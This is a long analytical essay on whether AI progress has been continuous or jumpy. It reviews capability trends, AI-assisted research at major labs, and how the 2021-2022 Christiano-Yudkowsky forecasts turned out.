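Leads since then have usually been short but have often gone to the same company. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen ECI records among reasoning models up to August 2026, while Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic one. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, no rival scored higher for seven months. But xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points in twelve weeks, a gap much smaller than the error in either score. A company can therefore hold first place for a long time without being far ahead, if it keeps improving about as fast as its rivals.

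### Whether the trends bent

Most of the reasoning models' lead over the older trend came from faster improvement after their initial jump. Since the first reasoning models, the ECI frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. By June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the best score was 162.5. On the older trend, the frontier wouldn't have reached that level until 2029. Reasoning models therefore went from about eight months ahead of the older trend to about three years ahead in less than two years.

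A forecaster couldn't have been sure of the change at first. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the next record was 133 to 141 on the reasoning trend and 127 to 138 for other models. The ranges overlapped until mid-February 2025, about five months later. By the end of that month, the range was 140.8 to 147.0 on the reasoning trend and 130.3 to 140.4 for other models. These calculations also use data from later models, which nobody had at the time.

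Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a bent line describes the data better than a straight one. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each measure's record and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. On three of the four measures (the ECI, the time horizons described below, and an index of mathematics tests), a jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep did best overall, though several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well.

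The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on this kind of work, but the researchers had only about a year of earlier data and could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers.

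Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1 came out. If that date is right, o1 can't fully explain the acceleration. Laboratories were also using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per question around that time, and these changes are hard to separate.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can do. It finds out how long skilled people take to complete each task, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 percent time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

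According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days from 2019 onward, but about every 131 days from 2023 onward. An older set of tasks had given 165 days for the more recent period, with an error range of 129 to 211 days. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week.

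Doubling every 3.6 months means a 10-fold increase each year, compared with about 3.6-fold at the long-run rate. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier commentary, expected the faster pace to be temporary. It argued that laboratories were rapidly increasing the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, and that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 once that share was large. METR's figures show no sign of this slowdown as of November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

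The exact numbers are much less certain than the direction. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. Small choices in the analysis also affect the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

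METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't find any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths implied by the METR trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied lengths were 33 times those of the tasks AI could do at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google. This gap doesn't rule out an acceleration, since progress on real work may have sped up from a lower starting point. But Naam also found that the length of tasks AI could do at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than people extrapolating the benchmark had predicted.

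A change in the trend is consistent with both views. Christiano accepted that a method that improves faster could change the slope, and the change was gradual enough for people to notice within months. A skeptic would emphasize that heavy spending on the old paradigm didn't let anyone forecast the new one by extrapolating. Each side is partly right, because the systems stayed close to one another but the old trend stopped being useful.

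### AI that helps build AI

Shulman expected progress to accelerate once AI began to speed up its own development. The evidence now available from inside the laboratories is mixed.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater organizational investment.

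The next month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These statements can both be true. As with computer chips, steady progress may take more and more research effort, and AI might be supplying much of that effort. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements, or an executive describing his products may have been less careful than the earlier report. The October report is better evidence about the rate of progress because it uses a measured index, though Google DeepMind designed that index.

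At Anthropic, by contrast, capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous year, according to Cotra's (2026) *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which summarizes an assessment by METR. That assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), draws on unusually broad access to the company's internal data. Mowshowitz's (2026) *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for this speedup. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

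Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling research labor. Cotra reasons that better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so AI would have to multiply labor by 4 to 9 (2² to 3²). Because good ideas would also run out faster, Cotra's rough guess is that the multiplier needed is currently about 10. Anthropic's staff informally estimate 12.

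Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the speedup to reinforcement learning, which let the same amount of research produce more progress than before. If reinforcement learning explains much of the speedup, its effect is hard to distinguish from that of AI's help with research.

Mowshowitz notes that how sudden Anthropic's progress looks depends on which models you plot. If you plot only the public models, you can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. If you add the models that the company used internally, the jump becomes part of a general acceleration. Christiano gave much the same explanation for Codex in 2021, pointing to the timing of releases.

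The continuity argument is consistent with both laboratories' accounts. Google DeepMind describes the ordinary case of steady progress, and Anthropic describes the acceleration Shulman predicted. But Anthropic's account also gives skeptics some support, because it suggests that one company could pull ahead quickly if its AI became much better at research than its rivals' AI. So far, the public scores show no such gap. On August 13, 2026, the best ECI score was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, while the trend was at 164.5, with a 90 percent range of 161.2 to 169.9. Progress in public models had therefore not sped up a second time by that date.

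### Claude Mythos and hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index and projected the trend since early 2025 forward. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released about two weeks later, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

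The jump with Mythos Preview was in turning known software flaws into working attacks. It could often make an exploit that let an attacker run any code they wanted, which earlier models could rarely do.

Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 organizations reported 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 average, and in May they reported 262 percent more. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people may have found more simply because they looked harder. In curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

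The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a second measurement. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could do with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the 4.7-month trend predicted.

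Hacking ability seems to have jumped more than general ability. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. It was only half a point above the general ECI trend, or about two weeks ahead. People also disagree about whose trend to use. In Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Naam calculates that Mythos broke Anthropic's own trend but not the trend for all laboratories, because Anthropic had gone from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed whether that comparison was meaningful. If Naam is right, much of the apparent leap was Anthropic catching up with the frontier, and Christiano always expected laboratories to do that often.

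Seven months is a small discontinuity by historical standards. Within weeks, a rival had a model almost half as far ahead of the trend, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview had performed about as well as that model. All of this fits Christiano's view. But a modest gain on an index took models from rarely succeeding at something to often succeeding, which is the kind of threshold effect Yudkowsky describes. Anthropic has also kept the details of a research advance behind the model secret, so outsiders can't rule out that one idea produced much of the gain. Mythos is therefore consistent with both views, and mainly shows that a jump of months can matter a great deal when it involves a dangerous skill.

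### Where the money goes

The continuity argument assumes that people invest heavily, and in total they clearly do. Figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) imply that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on data centers and chips for AI. They spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

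Growth of 80 percent in a year is very fast, but it is much less than the jump from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year that would have moved Christiano toward Yudkowsky's view. Capital spending also differs from research spending, since companies use most of their chips to serve customers and train models by known methods.

Yudkowsky and Byrnes care more about how the money is divided among research approaches. The companies don't publish that breakdown, so nobody outside them knows how much supports alternatives to scaled-up language models. Investors' funding of new laboratories to look for other approaches gives a rough idea.

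Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and the company had raised about $3 billion by late 2025. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said AI was returning to an "age of research," in which scaling up existing methods would no longer be enough. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The company develops world models, which learn to predict how the physical world changes instead of predicting text.

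Together, these two laboratories raised about $4 billion, roughly half a percent of what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026. In the earlier model of investment density, that share would be five of the 1,000 groups. If each had a 1 percent chance of success per year, the first discovery would take 20 years on average, and the field's total budget wouldn't shorten the wait.

This comparison probably exaggerates the imbalance. Large companies also pay for unusual research, and Sutskever argued that his company's budget goes further than it seems because bigger laboratories use so much of their computing power to serve customers. But having two laboratories doesn't guarantee two independent attempts at every promising idea. Safe Superintelligence has also said little about its methods, which may still involve language models.

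New laboratories don't always look for new paradigms, either. Thinking Machines, another startup founded by former OpenAI staff, released two language models in July 2026. The better one scored 150.2 on the ECI, about the same as GPT-5, which was released eleven months earlier. The startup's funding slightly increased research on the main paradigm and did little for the alternatives.

Investors are willing to give a billion dollars to a laboratory whose approach hasn't yet beaten language models at anything important. This is some evidence for Christiano's 2021 prediction that people would invest heavily in every technology relevant to powerful AI. It also supports the continuity argument by making it less likely that a promising idea will stay with a small group that can't afford to test it. A skeptic would say that these investors have funded famous scientists with well-known ideas, and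 that the decisive insight may come from someone they have never heard of.

Reasoning training was cheap enough for OpenAI to add to a model it had already paid for. If the next method is equally cheap, a large company could use it at huge scale almost immediately. A small laboratory would have to rent the hardware, and the companies that own most of it could start copying the method as soon as they learned how it worked.

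## The forecasts of 2021 and 2022 compared with what happened

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought the world already fit his own view, which left them little to bet on. When Christiano and colleagues looked for a bet that September, Christiano said he would extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky answered that any superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) would do the same, and that he would copy the superforecaster. For example, if Christiano predicted that Moore's law would hold for three more years, Yudkowsky would predict the same.

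Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but didn't know which, and he said he couldn't have picked out Go in 2015. Cotra therefore suggested betting on a basket of benchmarks, with Yudkowsky winning if more than a certain number rose above trend within two or three years. In Christiano and colleagues' later discussion, Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle what counts as a break. He also expected benchmark trends to hold better than most, because researchers aim at benchmarks.

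A short record can also easily mislead, because a big upward break is much stronger evidence than a quiet year. Suppose Christiano gives a field a 5 percent chance of such a break in any year, and Yudkowsky gives it 15 percent. A quiet year favors Christiano by 95 to 85, a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, while a break favors Yudkowsky by 15 to 5, a ratio of 3. It therefore takes about ten quiet years to balance one break.

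In November 2021, Yudkowsky presented EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games quickly, as a possible refutation of Christiano's view. It then emerged that the gain was probably much smaller than he had first thought and that DeepMind hadn't cared much about that task. DeepMind also published similar results almost at once. Yudkowsky conceded a "Bayes point" to Christiano. He added that even if progress came in jumps, Christiano would win small points in most weeks, while Yudkowsky would win back larger ones every year or two.

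They did put some forecasts on record:

| Forecast | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2022 to 2025 | Under 8% | Over 16% |
| AI solves the Olympiad's hardest problem in those years | 4% | No figure |
| Automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis before sustained 7% yearly world growth | One in three | 40 to 65% for a proof before the end of the world |
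| A clever idea worth more than four times the computing power, "in a few years" | Very surprising | Expected more gains as big as the transformer's |
| Income from coding assistants | Starts under $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Wide open |
| Nvidia's price advantage | Will erode | No forecast |
| More than $50 billion spent on one model or project | Consistent with his view | Possible, but a weak sign for Christiano |

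### Gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly six-problem contest for high school students. In November 2021, Metaculus users gave AI about an 8 percent chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it twice that. Christiano first said 4 percent, but he moved to 8 percent after looking through ten years of problems and finding that four correct solutions were enough for gold more often than he remembered.

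He set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The AI had to exist before that year's contest and work within its time limits. The rules they borrowed also required developers to release the program publicly, but neither man insisted on that.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points out of 42. That was exactly the gold cutoff, so Yudkowsky won. The contest's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and former medalists marked OpenAI's.

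Yudkowsky had given a 16 percent chance that an AI would win gold and Christiano 8 percent, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. On this evidence alone, someone who had thought the two men equally reliable should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor. One reader thought a doubling was far too much for a question neither man had studied closely, and suggested about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

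The bet may also have had little to do with their theories. When another reader took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, Christiano replied that most people working in deep learning probably agreed with Yudkowsky and would put the probability even higher than 16 percent. He guessed that most AI academics would side with him instead. He was uneasy about the bet because he had wanted Yudkowsky to make the more unusual prediction.

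Christiano separately put 4 percent on an AI solving "the single hardest problem" in any of the four contests. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, this usually meant problem 6. Problem 3 would count instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra.

The event to which Christiano gave a 4 percent chance didn't happen, though he was a little lucky in how he had worded it. In 2024, DeepMind's programs solved problem 6, which only five students managed, though some of the programs' solutions took up to three days. Under Christiano's wording, problem 3 counted instead that year, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and the programs failed to solve it. In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted, and neither laboratory's model solved it. Yudkowsky gave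 no figure, so the ratio between the two forecasts can't be calculated.

A former member of a competition jury had explained why winning gold might be much easier than solving the hardest problem. He wrote that in 2015 a program could have scored 35 points without being remotely able to solve the combinatorics problem at the end. He was thinking of special-purpose solvers for each type of problem. The 2025 winners were general language models, but they got the same score and missed the same kind of problem.

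Christiano also predicted that an AI that won gold would have only a 20 percent chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say 50 percent or more, since Yudkowsky expects AI to quickly surpass human ability. The AI solved five, and the chance of missing at least one problem was 80 percent for Christiano and 50 percent for Yudkowsky, which favors Christiano by a ratio of 1.6. This is weak evidence, because Yudkowsky never confirmed the number.

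The order of events also fits Christiano's view. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's programs scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they exceeded the time limits. AI reached silver first, then gold within a year. Christiano had said in advance that silver or bronze wouldn't surprise him.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In September 2021, Christiano wrote, "1/3 that RH has an automated proof before sustained 7%/year GWP growth?" (RH is the Riemann hypothesis, and GWP is gross world product, or total world output.) The proof came in November 2026. World output has been growing at about 3 percent a year, and growth reached only about 6 percent even in the 2021 rebound from the pandemic. A mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, so someone could object to calling it "automated," but its 17 million lines of Lean are too many to have been written by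 hand.

Yudkowsky answered a slightly different question. He put the odds of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 percent if the world had a fairly long time left, and 40 percent if it had only five years. He thought 7 percent growth was unlikely before the end, so for him the two questions were similar. More than five years have passed, so 65 percent is the fairer figure. Dividing it by Christiano's one in three gives a ratio of about 2 in Yudkowsky's favor, while using 40 percent would give 1.2.

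Christiano wouldn't have accepted the proof as strong evidence in their dispute. He told Yudkowsky that it was "not that surprising," because he didn't know where formal mathematics ranked among the useful things AI could do. He put it somewhere in the middle, or lower if mathematics turned out to resemble board games. He also expected 7 percent growth to come rather late, which left plenty of time for a proof first.

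Yudkowsky himself suspected that existing methods might be unusually good at problems like the Riemann hypothesis but still lack the major ideas needed for AGI. If so, the proof is compatible with his view but is not evidence that anyone has found those ideas.

Christiano named some events that would have been clearer evidence for Yudkowsky's view. One was AI that could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small. AI now writes a great deal of code, but companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which supports Christiano's view on that point. Another such event was AI that looked very smart but added little value. A machine that helps prove the Riemann hypothesis while world growth stays at 3 percent looks somewhat like that, although AI companies' income has grown very quickly.

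### The factor of four

Christiano's most direct forecast about jumps was that "in a few years" it would be very surprising to get "the equivalent of a factor of 4 jump" in computing power "from some clever innovation." Yudkowsky asked how many years he meant, but Christiano never gave a number. By an innovation, Christiano meant something that took little work to find compared with all the earlier work on the problem, and he wanted to measure the gain on a task that many people were already trying to improve.

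Yudkowsky replied that he did expect more gains as large as the transformer's, and that this was a promising place to look for a difference between their views. Neither gave a probability.

Reasoning models are the obvious test of these forecasts. They arrived three years later, in a crowded field, with an estimated gain of about tenfold. If "very surprising" means a 10 percent chance of a gain above fourfold, and Yudkowsky's expectation means a 50 percent chance, then a confirmed gain of that size would favor his view by a factor of 5.

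But nobody has confirmed it. The estimates run from 1 to 100, and about half the gain comes from letting the model think longer. Suppose an estimate like this is four times as likely to appear when the true gain is above fourfold as when it isn't. The ratio then falls from 5 to (0.5 × 4 + 0.5) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9), or about 1.9. These inputs are guesses, but any reasonable ones favor Yudkowsky here, though probably not by much.

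The case is weaker still because the method may not have been an innovation in Christiano's sense. OpenAI was one of the largest groups in the field, and outsiders don't know how much work the method took. Earlier that week, Christiano had also told Cotra and Yudkowsky that a single innovation might improve performance on any important task as much as making the model ten times larger, as long as such ideas accounted for a minority of progress. That standard is much looser than the factor of four, and reasoning models might well meet it.

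### Income from coding assistants

Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex in September 2021, when hardly anyone was paying for a coding assistant. Christiano expected its income to rise quickly to a starting point under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved massively in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered, half seriously, to bet on "literally anything else but" Christiano's forecast of yearly doubling.

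Christiano's forecast was far too low. GitHub Copilot, the first widely sold assistant based on Codex, went on sale in June 2022. If the industry had been earning $10 million a year then and its revenue had doubled every year, it would have been earning a little over $100 million a year by November 2025. By that month, Anthropic's Claude Code and the coding tool Cursor were each earning at a rate of about $1 billion a year. Their combined rate was roughly 20 times what he had forecast, excluding Copilot.

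He did better at predicting how smooth the growth would be. Steady growth from $10 million to $2 billion in that time would be nearly fivefold a year and would reach about $225 million in mid-2024. In July 2024, Microsoft's chief executive said that Copilot was already a bigger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. GitHub was reportedly earning $200 to $300 million a year when it was bought, so Copilot in mid-2024 was about where a smooth curve would put it.

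There are only three data points, though, and the first is Christiano's own guess. Revenue also grew much less smoothly for single products than for the industry as a whole. Claude Code reached an annualized revenue of a billion dollars only six months after its full public release.

Yudkowsky had suggested that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and that Yudkowsky should win if it looked "jumpier," but they never agreed how to measure the difference. Yudkowsky also warned that competition could keep earnings well below the value of the product. Only Christiano gave numbers, so there is no likelihood ratio for comparing their forecasts. Christiano was wrong about speed, but the limited data on jumps mildly supports his view.

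### Nvidia's lead

Christiano had estimated Nvidia's markup at tenfold. He predicted that the company "can't maintain that markup" and that its shares would fall relative to those of other companies exposed to AI. He agreed to use TSMC for comparison. He had made the same bet with his own money the year before and lost, because Nvidia's shares rose 70 percent while his other semiconductor shares rose 50 percent.

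He would have lost again, because between September 2021 and the end of 2025, Nvidia's share price rose about eightfold and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 65 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2022 to 75 percent three years later, which means its prices went from about 2.9 times its production costs to 4 times. These figures cover the whole company, so they can't be used to test his tenfold estimate, but the markup clearly didn't shrink.

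Christiano had expected Nvidia's lead to shrink as the market grew, but Nvidia kept its advantage while its data center revenue rose from about $11 billion to $115 billion a year over three years. Google has since become a more serious competitor. In October 2025, it agreed to let Anthropic use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Christiano set no deadline, so he may still turn out to be right.

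Yudkowsky said he had no counterprediction, and Christiano replied that he therefore couldn't claim afterwards to have been right. That is fair, so Yudkowsky gets no credit for the outcome. But the outcome is still evidence against Christiano's belief in short lead times. It is weak evidence about step size, because Nvidia can stay ahead for years through regular, predictable improvements.

### Fifty billion dollars

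Yudkowsky volunteered that an outside observer should treat spending of more than $50 billion on "particular AGI megaprojects" as weak evidence for Christiano's view. Spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, and he guessed that it was perhaps 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own. Christiano thought that the whole effort to build transformative AI, including chips and data centers, might cost around $10 trillion.

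When Yudkowsky repeated the offer later, he spoke of $50 billion "invested in a model," and the answer depends on which wording is used. No company has announced a training run that cost close to that much. If a $50 billion data center lasts five years, it costs about $10 billion a year before electricity, so using all of it for three months of training would cost $2.5 billion. If the offer is about a megaproject, though, a single program can easily qualify. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years.

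The second reading seems closer to what the two men were arguing about, which was how much money people would put into AI before it transformed the world. On that reading, Christiano gets a little credit. Yudkowsky gave no ratio for $50 billion, but "weakly" suggests about 1.5. He also said he could imagine reading such a headline years before the end of the world.

### Smaller forecasts

Some of their other predictions came true but didn't support one side over the other. In November 2021, Christiano's median forecast for 2024 was that AI would translate written conversations in real time about as well as a good bilingual speaker, and would probably handle speech too. Language models could do both by then. He also leaned toward Google having a large lead, which was less accurate, since other companies' general-purpose models were also among the best translators. Yudkowsky had mostly agreed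 with him about how translation would develop as a business.

Christiano also gave Tesla a one in three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If it didn't, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10 percent chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. Neither happened, which he had considered the more likely outcome. Yudkowsky had only asked the questions, so he can't be scored.

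Yudkowsky's general forecast was that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans at it. Mathematics fits this so far. In early 2022, OpenAI had a program that could solve two Olympiad problems, and AI reached the gold-medal standard three and a half years later. Chess programs, by contrast, took decades to get from strong amateur to world champion. But Christiano had also expected such transitions to take "years rather than decades," so the result is hardly evidence for one forecast over the other.

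### Speed is not the same as jumps

A reader of the Olympiad bet remarked that people tended to confuse slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. Most of his misses were about speed. AI won gold earlier than he thought likely, and the annual growth factor for coding income was more than twice what he expected. Before the Olympiad result, he had said that a gold medal would be significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, but he didn't describe it as a refutation of gradual progress.

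The Olympiad and Riemann hypothesis results both show that AI became good at mathematics quickly, so their ratios shouldn't be multiplied to give a factor of 4 in Yudkowsky's favor. After July 2025, Christiano would presumably have raised his odds of a proof too, so the second result adds much less than a factor of 2. An AI that improves smoothly but quickly would also have produced both results.

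The evidence from the forecasts about jumps is more evenly balanced between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Reasoning models favor Yudkowsky, perhaps by a factor of 2. The five Olympiad solutions, the steady growth of coding income and the EfficientZero episode each favor Christiano by less than that. Several of these numbers depend on guesses about what one of the two would have said, so the combined evidence could favor either of them.

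Christiano and Yudkowsky's largest disagreement is still unresolved. Christiano was willing to give a probability of more than 25 percent to four consecutive years of world economic growth above 10 percent before 2045, driven by automation. Yudkowsky thought AI would probably end the world before the economy ever grew that fast. Christiano admitted that a bet on this would be of little use to Yudkowsky, who could win it only shortly before the world ended.
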